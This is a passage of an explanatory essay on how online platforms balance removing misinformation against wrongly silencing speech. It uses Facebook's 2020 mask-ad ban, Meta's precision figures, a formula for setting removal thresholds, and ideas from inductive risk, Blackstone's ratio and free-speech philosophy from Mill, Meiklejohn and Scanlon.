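# Whose Values Should Set the Trade-off Between Removing Misinformation and Wrongly Silencing Speech?

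## What is being traded, and why are mistakes unavoidable?

Content moderation is the set of rules and systems by which an online platform removes, labels, demotes or leaves up what its users post. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the largest platforms began to use it much more aggressively against misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it knows it is false. (If that person intends to deceive, it is usually called disinformation.) A platform can mistakenly leave up a false claim that gets somebody hurt, or take down a post that should have stayed up. With any given system, reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, so somebody has to decide how many wrongful removals to accept in order to catch more misinformation. People disagree about what that number should be and who is entitled to set it.

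### Facebook's ban on mask advertisements

On March 6, 2020, Facebook announced a ban on advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from exploiting the health emergency for profit. The ban also covered commercial listings on Marketplace, its buying-and-selling section (Crutsinger, 2020, *Facebook bans ads for medical face masks amid coronavirus outbreak*, Associated Press).

Health workers were short of masks, and volunteers had started sewing them at home and coordinating donations on Facebook. A month into the ban, sewing organisers told Isaac that the company's automated moderation systems had been getting in their way for a week, according to the New York Times report *Facebook hampers do-it-yourself mask efforts*. MediaPost's *Facebook Apologizes For Inadvertently Hampering Homemade Mask Volunteers* reports that Facebook had threatened to stop some of them from posting or commenting,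 and to delete their groups. In Philadelphia, volunteers giving free masks to nurses and grocery staff told WHYY, the local public broadcaster, that Facebook had taken them for price gougers (*Philly volunteers sewing free face masks keep up with demand*). Facebook apologised and said its systems had "inadvertently blocked some efforts to donate supplies".

Meanwhile, the advertisements Facebook wanted to stop kept running. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* described a continuing problem with mask advertisements at both Facebook and Google after each company had announced a ban. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021), a law review article, opens with this case and cites a May 2020 BuzzFeed News report that Facebook was still making money from scammers' mask advertisements. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) found the same two complaints about platforms more generally. Automated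 filters had deleted hundreds of posts that linked to legitimate news articles, and critics said the companies were still missing the worst of the misinformation.

The mask ban targeted profiteering, so it was not strictly a misinformation rule. An advertisement for a real mask at an exorbitant price can be entirely true. But a rule against false medical claims is enforced through the same kind of system and fails in the same two ways.

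### Four outcomes, and how to count them

A post either breaks the rule or does not, and the platform either removes it or leaves it up, so there are four possible outcomes. If Facebook removes a profiteer's advertisement, that is a correct removal, or true positive. If it removes a volunteer's offer of free masks, that is a mistaken removal, or false positive. If it leaves a scam advertisement up, that is a false negative, also called missed misinformation when the rule targets misinformation. The fourth outcome, an acceptable post that stays up, is by far the most common and goes unnoticed.

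Suppose users write 10,000 posts, 100 of which break a rule against false medical claims, and the platform removes 80 posts in all.

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 60 (correct removals) | 40 (missed misinformation) | 100 |
| Does not break the rule | 20 (mistaken removals) | 9,880 | 9,900 |

Prevalence is the share of posts that break the rule, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Meta uses the word for the share of views that go to such posts, so widely viewed posts count for more. Precision is the share of removals that were correct under the rule, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the platform removes, here 20 out of 9,900, or about 0.2%.

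Precision and the false-positive rate describe the same twenty mistakes here but give very different impressions. The platform can truthfully say that it leaves 99.8% of acceptable posts alone, while a critic can point out that a quarter of its removals are wrong. To interpret a published error figure, readers need to know what the company divided by.

The last term is the threshold, which is how probable it must be that a post breaks the rule before the platform removes it. Suppose the platform in the table removes anything its software rates as at least 50% likely to break the rule, then raises the threshold to 90% to reduce wrongful removals. It now removes only 40 posts, 38 correctly and 2 by mistake. Precision rises to 95%, but the number of false medical claims left standing also rises, from 40 to 62. Whether it is worth missing 22 more false claims to spare 18 innocent posts depends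 on the relative weight, meaning how bad one judges a wrongful removal to be compared with a missed piece of misinformation. A simple formula turns that judgement into a threshold.

All of these counts leave out whether the rule itself is right, and the mask case shows why that matters. Many experts were recommending masks well before the World Health Organization changed its advice in early June 2020. On June 10 Facebook, noting that official guidance had "evolved", scaled back its ban to allow the promotion of non-medical masks. Suppose Facebook had removed a tailor's advertisement for cloth masks in May. If the ban covered the advertisement, the removal counts as correct. Yet there is a good case that the rule should never have forbidden it. That would make the removal unjustified, meaning that the post broke the rule but the rule was at fault. Wrongful removal covers both mistaken and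 unjustified removals.

Company error figures count only mistaken removals, meaning removals of content that complied with the company's own rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), for instance, counts content that Meta removed but that complied with its Community Standards. A company that writes a very broad rule and enforces it flawlessly can therefore silence many people and record no errors. It is hard to see how a company could count unjustified removals instead, since that would require agreement on what the rules ought to be.

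Critics tend to call both kinds of wrongful removal censorship. Strictly, the word means the suppression of speech by a state. In the United States, the First Amendment restrains the government, while private platforms have speech rights of their own. More loosely, the word covers companies too. The Federalist, a conservative American magazine, called the trouble over home-made masks another episode in Facebook's "never-ending quest to censor content".

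### Why scale guarantees mistakes

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the problem lies in expecting better engineers to get cases like the mask story right. His argument in *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, a November 2019 essay, rests largely on multiplication. Suppose a platform gets 99.9% of its decisions right. At 1,000 decisions a day it makes one mistake, which most people could live with. At a million decisions it makes 1,000 mistakes. Facebook's users were reportedly uploading 350 million photographs a day, so the same accuracy would leave 350,000 mistakes every day on photographs alone. Journalists who look for these mistakes will always find some, and will ask why Facebook didn't find them.

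Masnick says the numbers are only illustrative, and the "theorem" is a joking nod to the economist Kenneth Arrow's result about voting systems. The arithmetic shows only that, at enormous volume, any error rate above zero produces an enormous number of mistakes, which is a narrower claim than the title. It doesn't rule out a lower error rate (at 99.99% accuracy, the 350,000 mistakes become 35,000) or distinguish wrongful removals from misses.

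Masnick's other, more fundamental argument is that some posts have no settled right answer, so a system cannot be accurate about them. Techdirt once had a conference of content moderation specialists act as moderators for an hour and gave them eight cases. Even with time to talk, the specialists did not reach unanimous agreement on any of them.

Douek reports that Facebook took action on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, or about 1.1 million a day. That figure excludes spam and fake accounts, which would bring the quarter's total above 2.4 billion. It also excludes every post that Facebook considered and decided to keep.

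No company can do this by hand, so platforms automate, and the automated tools also err in both directions. Matching tools compare new posts with a database of material the platform has already classified. They will flag terrorist footage even when a news programme is reporting on it, and they can miss a slightly altered copy. After the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook found at least 800 visually distinct versions of the attacker's video. Predictive tools, which estimate whether a new post breaks a rule, face a harder task, and Douek judged them brittle and easy to fool on the evidence available in 2021. A study for the European Parliament by Giovanni Sartor and Andrea Loreggia, which Douek quotes, states that at a given level of technical performance, a tool can usually miss less only by wrongly flagging more. A better tool can reduce both errors at once, but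 somebody must still choose how readily the platform's current tool flags posts.

Douek doubts that smaller platforms would reduce mistakes. Splitting Facebook into twenty companies would spread the same volume of posts, and the same errors, over twenty moderation departments.

Douek concludes from this that if error is certain, demanding that platforms stop making mistakes is futile, and the useful questions are what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. Much of the later debate builds on this conclusion. On this view, the designers of a moderation system aim to get most decisions right most of the time, rather than every one, and they choose the direction in which it errs. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, has described how policy teams test different rules and compare their false-positive rates before choosing one.

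Such a choice was especially visible in the spring of 2020, when platforms sent their human moderators home and relied more on software. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all warned users to expect more mistakes, which in practice meant more wrongful removals. They could instead have used less automation and tolerated more rule-breaking posts. Douek considers this an unusually easy choice, since the sites would otherwise have filled with spam and dangerous health claims, and does not treat it as a model for ordinary times.

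American courts have made the opposite choice in constitutional law. They will strike down a whole statute that covers too much protected speech, even if it also covers plenty of speech that the government may prohibit. Douek cites the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who summarized the doctrine as not tolerating false positives.

An obvious objection to thinking about speech in averages is that people hold rights individually, and a low error rate elsewhere is no comfort to a volunteer who is about to lose her sewing group. Douek concedes that the position is unsatisfying, but answers that no legal system guarantees anyone an accurate decision, and that burdens of proof, for example, also distribute errors between the parties. This answers people who demand perfection. It is a weaker reply to people who ask what entitles a company to choose the errors, since a court's burden of proof comes from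 public law and a platform's threshold comes from its own staff. Douek acknowledges that private platforms have no constitutional mandate for this kind of balancing.

### What Meta's error figures show

Meta was removing millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company estimated that one to two out of every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, which means a precision of 80% to 90%. The estimate excluded actions against large-scale spam attacks.

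In January 2025 Meta said it wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Meta reported that by the end of March it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States.

SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argued that the numbers had improved partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Removal counts lend this some support. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025. If a company halves its removals and its precision stays the same, it also halves its mistaken removals, even though its judgement has not improved. The comparison is rough because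 Meta's claim concerned only the United States, but it shows why a fall in mistakes means little unless the number of removals is also known.

Meta began publishing a global precision figure later that year. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Of hundreds of billions of pieces of content, Meta had removed less than 1%, and less than 0.1% by mistake. Nightingale, drawing on Meta's release, reported the underlying counts in the Post Millennial as more than 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. The Facebook count comes to about 400,000 a day, close to Masnick's hypothetical figure.

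The next quarter was steady except for a bug that, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company called a very brief period. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of around 91% on Facebook and around 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Instagram's rise from 87% to 92% in under a year looks like real progress on a consistent measure. Comparisons with December 2024 are less reliable because the earlier estimate excluded spam attacks.

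These percentages cover all of Meta's rules, not just those on misinformation, and spam far outnumbers everything else. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook, compared with fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Meta warns that overall precision mostly reflects the areas with the most removals. If misinformation accounted for one removal in a hundred, precision on misinformation could fall from 91% to 50% and overall precision would change by less than half a percentage point.

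Meta also assesses the accuracy of its own removals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers sample removed content and label each item as violating the company's policies or not, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. This should catch careless mistakes, but it cannot catch a misreading of the rules that the reviewers share. Labels also shift with training. When Meta's measured prevalence of nudity and of violent content rose in the third quarter of 2025, the company attributed this largely to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work.

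A global average error rate can also hide higher error rates in some languages. In November 2026, several unnamed Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's newer AI moderation, which arrived alongside mass layoffs, frequently removes acceptable posts and struggles most with nuance in languages other than English. Meta replied that the newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people in its own tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the software does better than people on average but worse in smaller languages.

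The largest gap is that precision doesn't count the violations a platform missed. A company that removed only one post all year, correctly, would score 100%. Meta acknowledges that enforcing too narrowly misses violations, while enforcing too broadly harms ordinary users. Its higher thresholds in early 2025 may have let some more violations through. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from between 0.06% and 0.07% to about 0.09% in that quarter, and Meta attributed the increase partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Prevalence in most other categories barely changed, which suggests that many of the removals Meta gave up had achieved very little, at least in the areas where it measures prevalence.

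## Why can accuracy alone not fix the acceptable error rate?

When Meta raised its thresholds in early 2025, it probably accepted a little more violent content in exchange for fewer mistaken removals. Better measurement could give exact numbers for both, but it could not show whether the exchange was a good one, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Anyone with a view on how bad each kind is can use it to calculate a threshold with a few lines of algebra.

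### From relative weight to threshold

Let p be the probability that a post is misinformation. Let M be the harm that removing it would avert if it is misinformation, and W the harm that removing it would do if it isn't. Removal then brings an expected gain of p × M and an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and it is worthwhile when the gain is larger:

p × M > (1 − p) × W

Gathering the terms in p gives p × (W + M) > W, and therefore

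p > W / (W + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad (W = M), the threshold is 0.5, and the platform should remove any post that is more likely than not to be misinformation. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss (W = 9M), the threshold rises to 0.9. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal (M = 4W), the threshold falls to 0.2, and the platform should remove many posts that are probably fine.

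That last result matches how hospitals work. As the philosopher Heather Douglas points out in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms so that they miss as few heart attacks as possible.

M is the harm that removal prevents, which may be much less than the harm the falsehood does, because people may already have seen it or find it elsewhere. The formula also takes the rule as given. If the rule forbids a claim that is true and useful, removing the claim prevents no harm, so M is zero and the threshold rises to 1.

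The reasoning is an ordinary case of choosing the act with the better expected result. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrated it with a frozen lake. If a skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and would dislike a soaking as much as she would enjoy an afternoon's skating, she should skate. Jeffrey noted that the calculation needs only ratios, so we only have to say how bad a wrongful removal is compared with missing a piece of misinformation, not how bad it is in absolute terms.

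According to Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, various legal tests similarly amount to imposing liability or a prohibition once the evidence passes a set strength. Stating the threshold in terms of evidence shows how demanding it is when misinformation is rare. If 1% of posts are misinformation, the odds before anyone looks at a post are 99 to 1 that it is acceptable. To raise p, the probability that the post is misinformation, to 0.5, the evidence must be 99 times as likely to appear on misinformation as on an acceptable post.

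### A million posts

Suppose users write a million posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are misinformation. The platform can run its software on a lenient or a strict setting, or remove nothing. The lenient setting, which requires little evidence for a removal, catches 90% of the misinformation and wrongly removes 1% of the acceptable posts. It makes 9,000 correct removals and 9,900 mistaken ones, a precision of 48%. The strict setting, which requires much stronger evidence, catches 60% of the misinformation and wrongly removes 0.1% of the acceptable posts. It makes 6,000 correct removals and 990 mistaken ones, a precision of 86%.

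The table shows the total harm of each option under the three weights already used, where one missed post counts as one unit of harm.

| | Missed | Mistaken removals | Decisions that are correct | Harm if M = 4W | Harm if W = M | Harm if W = 9M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient setting | 1,000 | 9,900 | 98.9% | 3,475 | 10,900 | 90,100 |
| Strict setting | 4,000 | 990 | 99.5% | 4,248 | 4,990 | 12,910 |
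| Remove nothing | 10,000 | 0 | 99.0% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The least harmful choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful removal. If a miss is four times as bad, the lenient setting does the least harm. If the two are equally bad, the strict setting does. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, removing nothing does the least harm.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whether it silences an innocent user or misses a false claim, so it ranks the options exactly as the W = M column does. An operator who chooses the most accurate option is therefore judging those two mistakes to be equally bad. By the same measure, doing nothing beats the lenient setting, even though doing nothing leaves every false cure up.

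Moving from the lenient to the strict setting spares 8,910 acceptable posts but misses 3,000 more pieces of misinformation. The strict setting is therefore better than the lenient one only if a wrongful removal counts at least about a third as much as a miss (3,000 / 8,910). If a wrongful removal counts more than about six times as much as a miss (6,000 / 990), the strict setting is worse than removing nothing. Someone who gives wrongful removals that much weight might still want some removals, but only under an even stricter setting.

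Measurement can still rule out some options. If a rival tool caught only 60% of the misinformation while wrongly removing 1% of acceptable posts, nobody should choose it over the lenient setting, whatever their values. Douek worries that talk of unavoidable error will excuse avoidable failures. In August 2020 Facebook left up an event page on which a militia called for people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an operational mistake. It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, accounting for two thirds of all event reports that day. Facebook could probably have acted on those reports without wrongly removing any more acceptable speech.

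### Why average precision hides the weight

A reader can't work out how much weight a company places on wrongful removals from its published precision. Precision is an average over all removals, but that weight can be inferred only from the most doubtful ones.

In the million-post example, moving from the strict to the lenient setting adds 11,910 removals, of which only 3,000 (25%) are correct, although the lenient setting's overall precision is 48%. A platform that makes these extra removals is acting as if a miss were about three times as bad as a wrongful removal.

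Two platforms can also publish the same precision while holding different values. Suppose one removes any post that is at least 50% likely to be misinformation. If 900 of its removals are 99% likely to be misinformation and 100 are 50% likely, its precision is about 94%. Another removes only posts that are at least 90% likely to be misinformation. If it removes 1,000 posts, each about 94% likely, its precision is also about 94%. The first platform treats a wrongful removal and missed misinformation as equally bad, while the second treats a wrongful removal as nine times as bad. Meta's overall precision of around 91% is compatible with either attitude. To learn which attitude a company holds, outsiders would need to know how often its least certain removals are right.

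A single threshold would be a poor guide to a company's values, because the same values yield different thresholds for different posts. Suppose someone thinks that wrongly removing a post is equally bad whatever its subject. If removing a post about a fake cancer cure prevents nine times as much harm as a wrongful removal causes, the threshold for such posts is 0.1. If removing a made-up story about an actor's divorce prevents only a ninth as much harm as a wrongful removal causes, the threshold is 0.9.

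Estimating M for a particular claim is difficult, but fact-checkers already have to do something similar because they can't check everything. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) describes a model for assessing whether a specific false claim could cause or contribute to a specific harm. W varies too, since losing a nurse's warning matters more than losing a holiday photograph. M and W are also totals across many people. *Risk Analysis in Automated Misinformation Detection* (2026) proposes simple models that weight the risks by an item's impact on each group with a stake in the decision.

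Thresholds also vary between platforms, even where people agree about the harm. Douek describes how the internet company Cloudflare offered its customers a tool that compares uploaded images with a database of known images of child sexual abuse. Cloudflare had to decide how close a match should be before the tool flagged an image. It worried that flagging anything remotely similar would overwhelm the people who handle the reports with false alarms. It let each customer choose a threshold, and expected this to catch more abuse than one global standard would.

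### Formal models of distortion and free speech

Some computer scientists have treated the whole trade-off as an optimisation problem. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, drop accuracy as a goal, on the ground that users' posts come with no true labels for a filter to match. They model a user who has something to say but is tempted to bend it towards a harmful trend to get attention. If the user's intended post is x, the user publishes whichever post z gives the highest value of

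z·e − c‖z − x‖²

Here e is the direction of the trend, so z·e is the attention gained, and c is how much the user dislikes departing from the intended message. If the filter blocks z, the attention is zero.

With no filter, the user moves to x + e/2c. If the filter forbids that point but allows x, the user posts at the nearest permitted point instead. This reduces what Ahmadi and colleagues call social distortion, the squared distance between what the user meant and what the user posted. But the filter also blocks some people outright. The platform must therefore minimize distortion while keeping the share of users whose preferred post would fail the filter below a limit, θ.

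Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even for very simple filters, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore approximate it by adding a penalty for restricted speech, weighted by λ, and test the method on artificial data.

In the paper's toy example, as the filter's boundary moves from blocking nearly everything to blocking nearly nothing, the share of posts left up rises steadily, while the reduction in distortion rises and then falls. Loosening the filter improves both until the peak, so nobody should want a filter set before it. Past the peak, leaving more posts up means reducing distortion less. Someone must therefore choose θ or λ before the mathematics can be used to find a good filter.

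Distortion in this model also differs from falsehood, because a user who sincerely believes in a fake cure and posts exactly that belief adds no distortion. The speech limit counts every blocked user equally, which is itself a judgement about whose speech matters.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science had a version of this debate seventy years ago. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that values necessarily enter into the conclusions scientists reach, contrary to the common view that they should influence only which questions scientists study. Because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles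 is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the problem that way.

Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, later called this problem inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

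Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. Tests on a batch of polio vaccine might make it highly probable that the batch is free of active virus. That probability could be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a doctor inoculating a child. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict may be wrong for one of them. Applying the doctor's stricter standard to everybody doesn't help, because the monkey then goes without a vaccine it should have had. So the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide according to what is at stake.

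Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that kind of hypothesis than any other, but conceded that the objection was one of the weightiest against his view. He also admitted that his view bears little resemblance to ordinary science. Textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

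Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), applied the argument to the choices researchers make before they can report any probability. They have to choose a method, classify what they observe and adopt background assumptions, and an error in any of these can hurt people. Her main example is a 1978 study that examined slides of rat livers for tumours after the rats were exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the same slides and disagreed about how much cancer there was. A pathologist who tends to call doubtful slides cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while one who tends to call them healthy risks regulation that is too weak. Policymakers who receive only the final cancer rate can't apply their own values to these choices because they never see them.

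Not everyone accepts the argument. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's original version but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, grant that a recent critic, Brian MacGillivray, has refuted some versions of the argument, but maintain that enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

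The most disputed premise, that a decision can't be avoided, is true in content moderation. Perhaps scientists can avoid accepting or rejecting hypotheses, but a platform that waits for better evidence must still either leave the post up or take it down in the meantime.

Jeffrey's division of labour carries over quite well. Engineers can build software that estimates a probability and leave the threshold to a policy team, much as Cloudflare left it to customers. This is sensible because skill at building classifiers doesn't qualify someone to weigh speech against health. But the policy team still has to make that value judgement when it sets the threshold.

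Rudner's point about probabilities seems less troubling here than in science, because a platform can test its estimates in bulk. If reviewers look at a large sample of posts that the software scored at 0.9 and find that nine in ten are misinformation, the scores are about right. But this test, like Meta's precision checks, assumes that the reviewers' labels are correct. Douglas's rat livers are a close parallel, because somebody has to decide what the software should learn to call misinformation. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues point out in *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification* that the people who build these models have to assume that certain sources of "truth" are legitimate and authoritative, and that technical papers rarely discuss the consequences. If engineers had taken the World Health Organization's advice as the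 truth in April 2020, their software might well have given a high p to a post urging everybody to wear a mask, and no choice of threshold would have corrected that. Yee concludes in *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science* that because misinformation is a value-laden category, models of it need more democratic assessment than they have had.

### Blackstone's ratio

Courts have the opposite preference to emergency rooms. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) also cites John Fortescue, who wanted a ratio of twenty to one, and Matthew Hale, who proposed five to one. Blackstone's ratio prevailed, and lawyers learn it early in law school, according to Volokh's *n Guilty Men*.

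If the ratio describes how bad one mistake is compared with the other, the threshold formula turns it into a standard of proof. Blackstone's ratio of ten to one gives 10/11, or about 91%, while Hale's gives 83% and Fortescue's 95%. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Weinstein made a similar conversion and put Blackstone's standard at somewhat more than 90%.

However, Blackstone seems to be counting people, which is easy to confuse with weighing harms. DeKay (1996) showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that a 91% threshold does not necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The ratio also depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty. The same threshold can therefore produce any ratio, including one with more wrongful convictions than wrongful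 acquittals.

Suppose a moderation tool gives 1,000 posts a 92% probability of being misinformation and is certain that everything else is fine. With a threshold of 91%, the platform removes all 1,000, wrongly removing about 80 and missing no misinformation. Now suppose a weaker tool never rates any post above 80%. With the same threshold, the platform removes nothing and misses all the misinformation, even though the operator's values are the same.

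So a regulator who wanted to apply Blackstone's principle to platforms should not demand ten misses for every wrongful removal. A platform could meet that target by missing more misinformation, without sparing any innocent posts. DeKay blames the wish for a particular ratio of errors, not the use of probability thresholds. He quotes a better approach from Justice Harlan, who wrote in a 1970 Supreme Court case that the choice of a standard of proof should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two mistakes.

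Even as a statement about harm, ten to one may not suit moderation. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), an article in the Harvard Law Review, traces the principle's rise largely to a period when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and finds no compelling justification for it today. If the death penalty explains the ratio, it is hard to see why the ratio should govern the removal of a post that the platform can restore. Douek agrees that losing a post or an account usually matters less than a state punishment. But she adds that most automated moderation happens at upload, so it prevents people from speaking, whereas courts normally act afterwards. Analogies with criminal law therefore give a platform a reason to think about how much weight to give each kind of error, but little help in choosing the weights.

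Courts also give little reason to hope that institutions will state their weights openly. Pi and colleagues find it odd that judges readily quote Blackstone's number but refuse to define reasonable doubt for juries, numerically or otherwise. In 1887 an Indiana court upheld a trial judge's refusal to read Blackstone's maxim to the jury. Studies of mock juries and surveys of judges find that people understand "reasonable doubt" in very different ways, so two defendants with almost identical cases may get different verdicts. Moderators face the same problem when they have to remove whatever is "likely" to be false, with no agreed idea of how likely.

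### Can anyone compare the two harms?

All of this assumes that W and M can be compared. A sceptic may reply that a silenced opinion and a poisoned patient have no common measure. Justice Antonin Scalia made the best-known complaint of this type in a 1988 Supreme Court case, where he wrote that balancing competing interests is like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

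Douek answers that critics overstate how arbitrary balancing is and how much certainty the alternatives offer. A judge who sorts speech into protected and unprotected categories has to weigh interests when drawing up the categories. But she grants that the problem is worse for platforms than for courts, because platforms have no settled list of the interests that count, no doctrine on how to weigh them and no special competence in assessing them.

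By the threshold formula, any platform that removes posts above a certain probability is already acting on a ratio between the two harms. If it removes posts at 0.8, it behaves as though a wrongful removal were four times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone there believes the harms are comparable. The platform therefore can't avoid acting on a comparison, but this doesn't refute Scalia, since people can behave as though they had made a comparison without having a good basis for it.

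A decision also doesn't always need a precise ratio. If someone can say only that a wrongful removal is between half as bad and five times as bad as a miss, that is still enough to choose a setting in the million-post example. The strict setting there is the best of the three options for any weight between about a third and six. Incommensurability causes trouble when the range includes a break-even point between two settings. Reasonable people can then support either setting, and more data about error rates will not resolve their disagreement.

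### Do rights forbid the sum?

Others object to doing the calculation at all, however good the numbers. Douek attributes to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin the view that subjecting rights to balancing denies them altogether. On this view, if people have a right to speak, a platform may not silence some of them because doing so produces a better overall result.

Taken literally, this makes W infinitely large compared with M. The threshold then rises to 1, and the platform may remove nothing, because no post is ever quite certain to be misinformation. The same reasoning would protect spam, since spam filters also catch innocent messages. Douek points out that such a platform would soon fill with material that drives its users away. She also argues that balancing need not be bad for speech, because whoever does it can give speech a very heavy weight. She quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's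 observation that a procedure that plans for some errors will often make fewer than one that in theory makes none.

A more modest version of the objection still holds. Rights might limit the calculation without replacing it. For example, a platform could refuse to remove posts for their political viewpoint, even if the calculation favors removal, or could cap the share of mistakes that falls on any one group. Much like θ in the model by Ahmadi and colleagues, these limits narrow the choice of thresholds, but somebody still has to pick the cap.

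The objection also applies to the volunteer, who loses her sewing group for the sake of a better total. But the stranger who might otherwise see a false cure has interests too, and perhaps rights, and didn't agree to be put at risk to protect the volunteer. The two cases differ because the platform itself silences the volunteer, whereas it only fails to protect the stranger from somebody else's falsehood. Many people think it worse to do harm than to allow it. They can express this by setting W at several times M, which raises the threshold without abolishing it. The distinction is weaker when the platform's own recommendations showed the stranger the false cure.

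## What is lost when a post is wrongly removed?

A wrongful removal harms the volunteer who loses her sewing group, but many philosophers of free speech think the larger loss falls on other people. These might be the people who would have read her posts, or anyone the same power might silence next. Because these philosophers disagree about what the loss is, they would also put very different numbers on W, the harm of a wrongful removal in the threshold formula.

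### Four accounts of the loss

In *On Liberty*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1859) argued that silencing people mainly harms everyone else, including people not yet born. If the harm fell mainly on the people silenced, he reasoned, it would matter whether they were few or many. He thought that those who reject the silenced opinion lose the most. If the opinion is true, they miss the chance to correct a mistake. If it is false, they miss the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from having to defend it. Mill added that a false opinion very often contains some part of the truth that the prevailing view lacks.

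If Mill is right, a count of mistaken removals is a poor measure of the loss. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts at random. Other users are probably still making nearly all the same points. Now suppose it removes 1,000 posts that all make the same true claim, because its software wrongly classifies that claim as false. The false-positive rate is the same, but in the second case readers may never come across the claim. Automated systems are prone to this kind of mistake, since a tool that misclassifies one post will usually misclassify copies of it too.

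Mill held that people may act on their opinions despite being fallible, but that this doesn't justify suppressing dissent. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, and few people conclude that they should never do either. We may act on an opinion, Mill argued, because other people have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed. Anyone who suppresses the refutations destroys that reason for confidence. If a platform had removed every post that disagreed with the World Health Organization about masks in April 2020, its users could no longer have taken the lack of disagreement there as a sign that the advice was sound.

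On Howard's reading in *Freedom of Speech*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Mill held only that open argument is a better way to find the truth than an arbiter who suppresses whatever he thinks false. That claim doesn't require truth to win every debate, and Howard notes that few scholars now believe it always does, given the evidence on how limited people's reasoning is. Mill made an exception where there is no time to argue. A newspaper may call corn dealers starvers of the poor, but the law may punish someone who shouts it to an excited mob outside a dealer's house. A fake cure that spreads during an outbreak falls somewhere between these two cases. Scholars dispute how much Mill meant to concede, and *Defense of Mill's Argument for the Practical Inseparability of the Liberties* defends an absolutist reading.

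The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn based his defense of free speech on self-government. He argued that citizens who decide public questions need to hear everything relevant to those questions, including proposals to abolish democracy. His model was the town meeting, where, in his view, it matters more that everything worth saying gets said than that everybody speaks. On this view, a platform does serious damage if it wrongly removes the only post to point out a flaw in a vaccine mandate. It does much less damage if it removes the fiftieth post to make the same point, or a gardening tip.

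In 1972, T. M. Scanlon based a theory of free speech on the listener's autonomy. Autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on, and a government they could accept as legitimate may not make those decisions for them. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list the two harms that, on this theory, can never justify restricting speech. One is that people come to hold false beliefs. The other is that people do harmful things merely because the speech persuaded them those things were worth doing.

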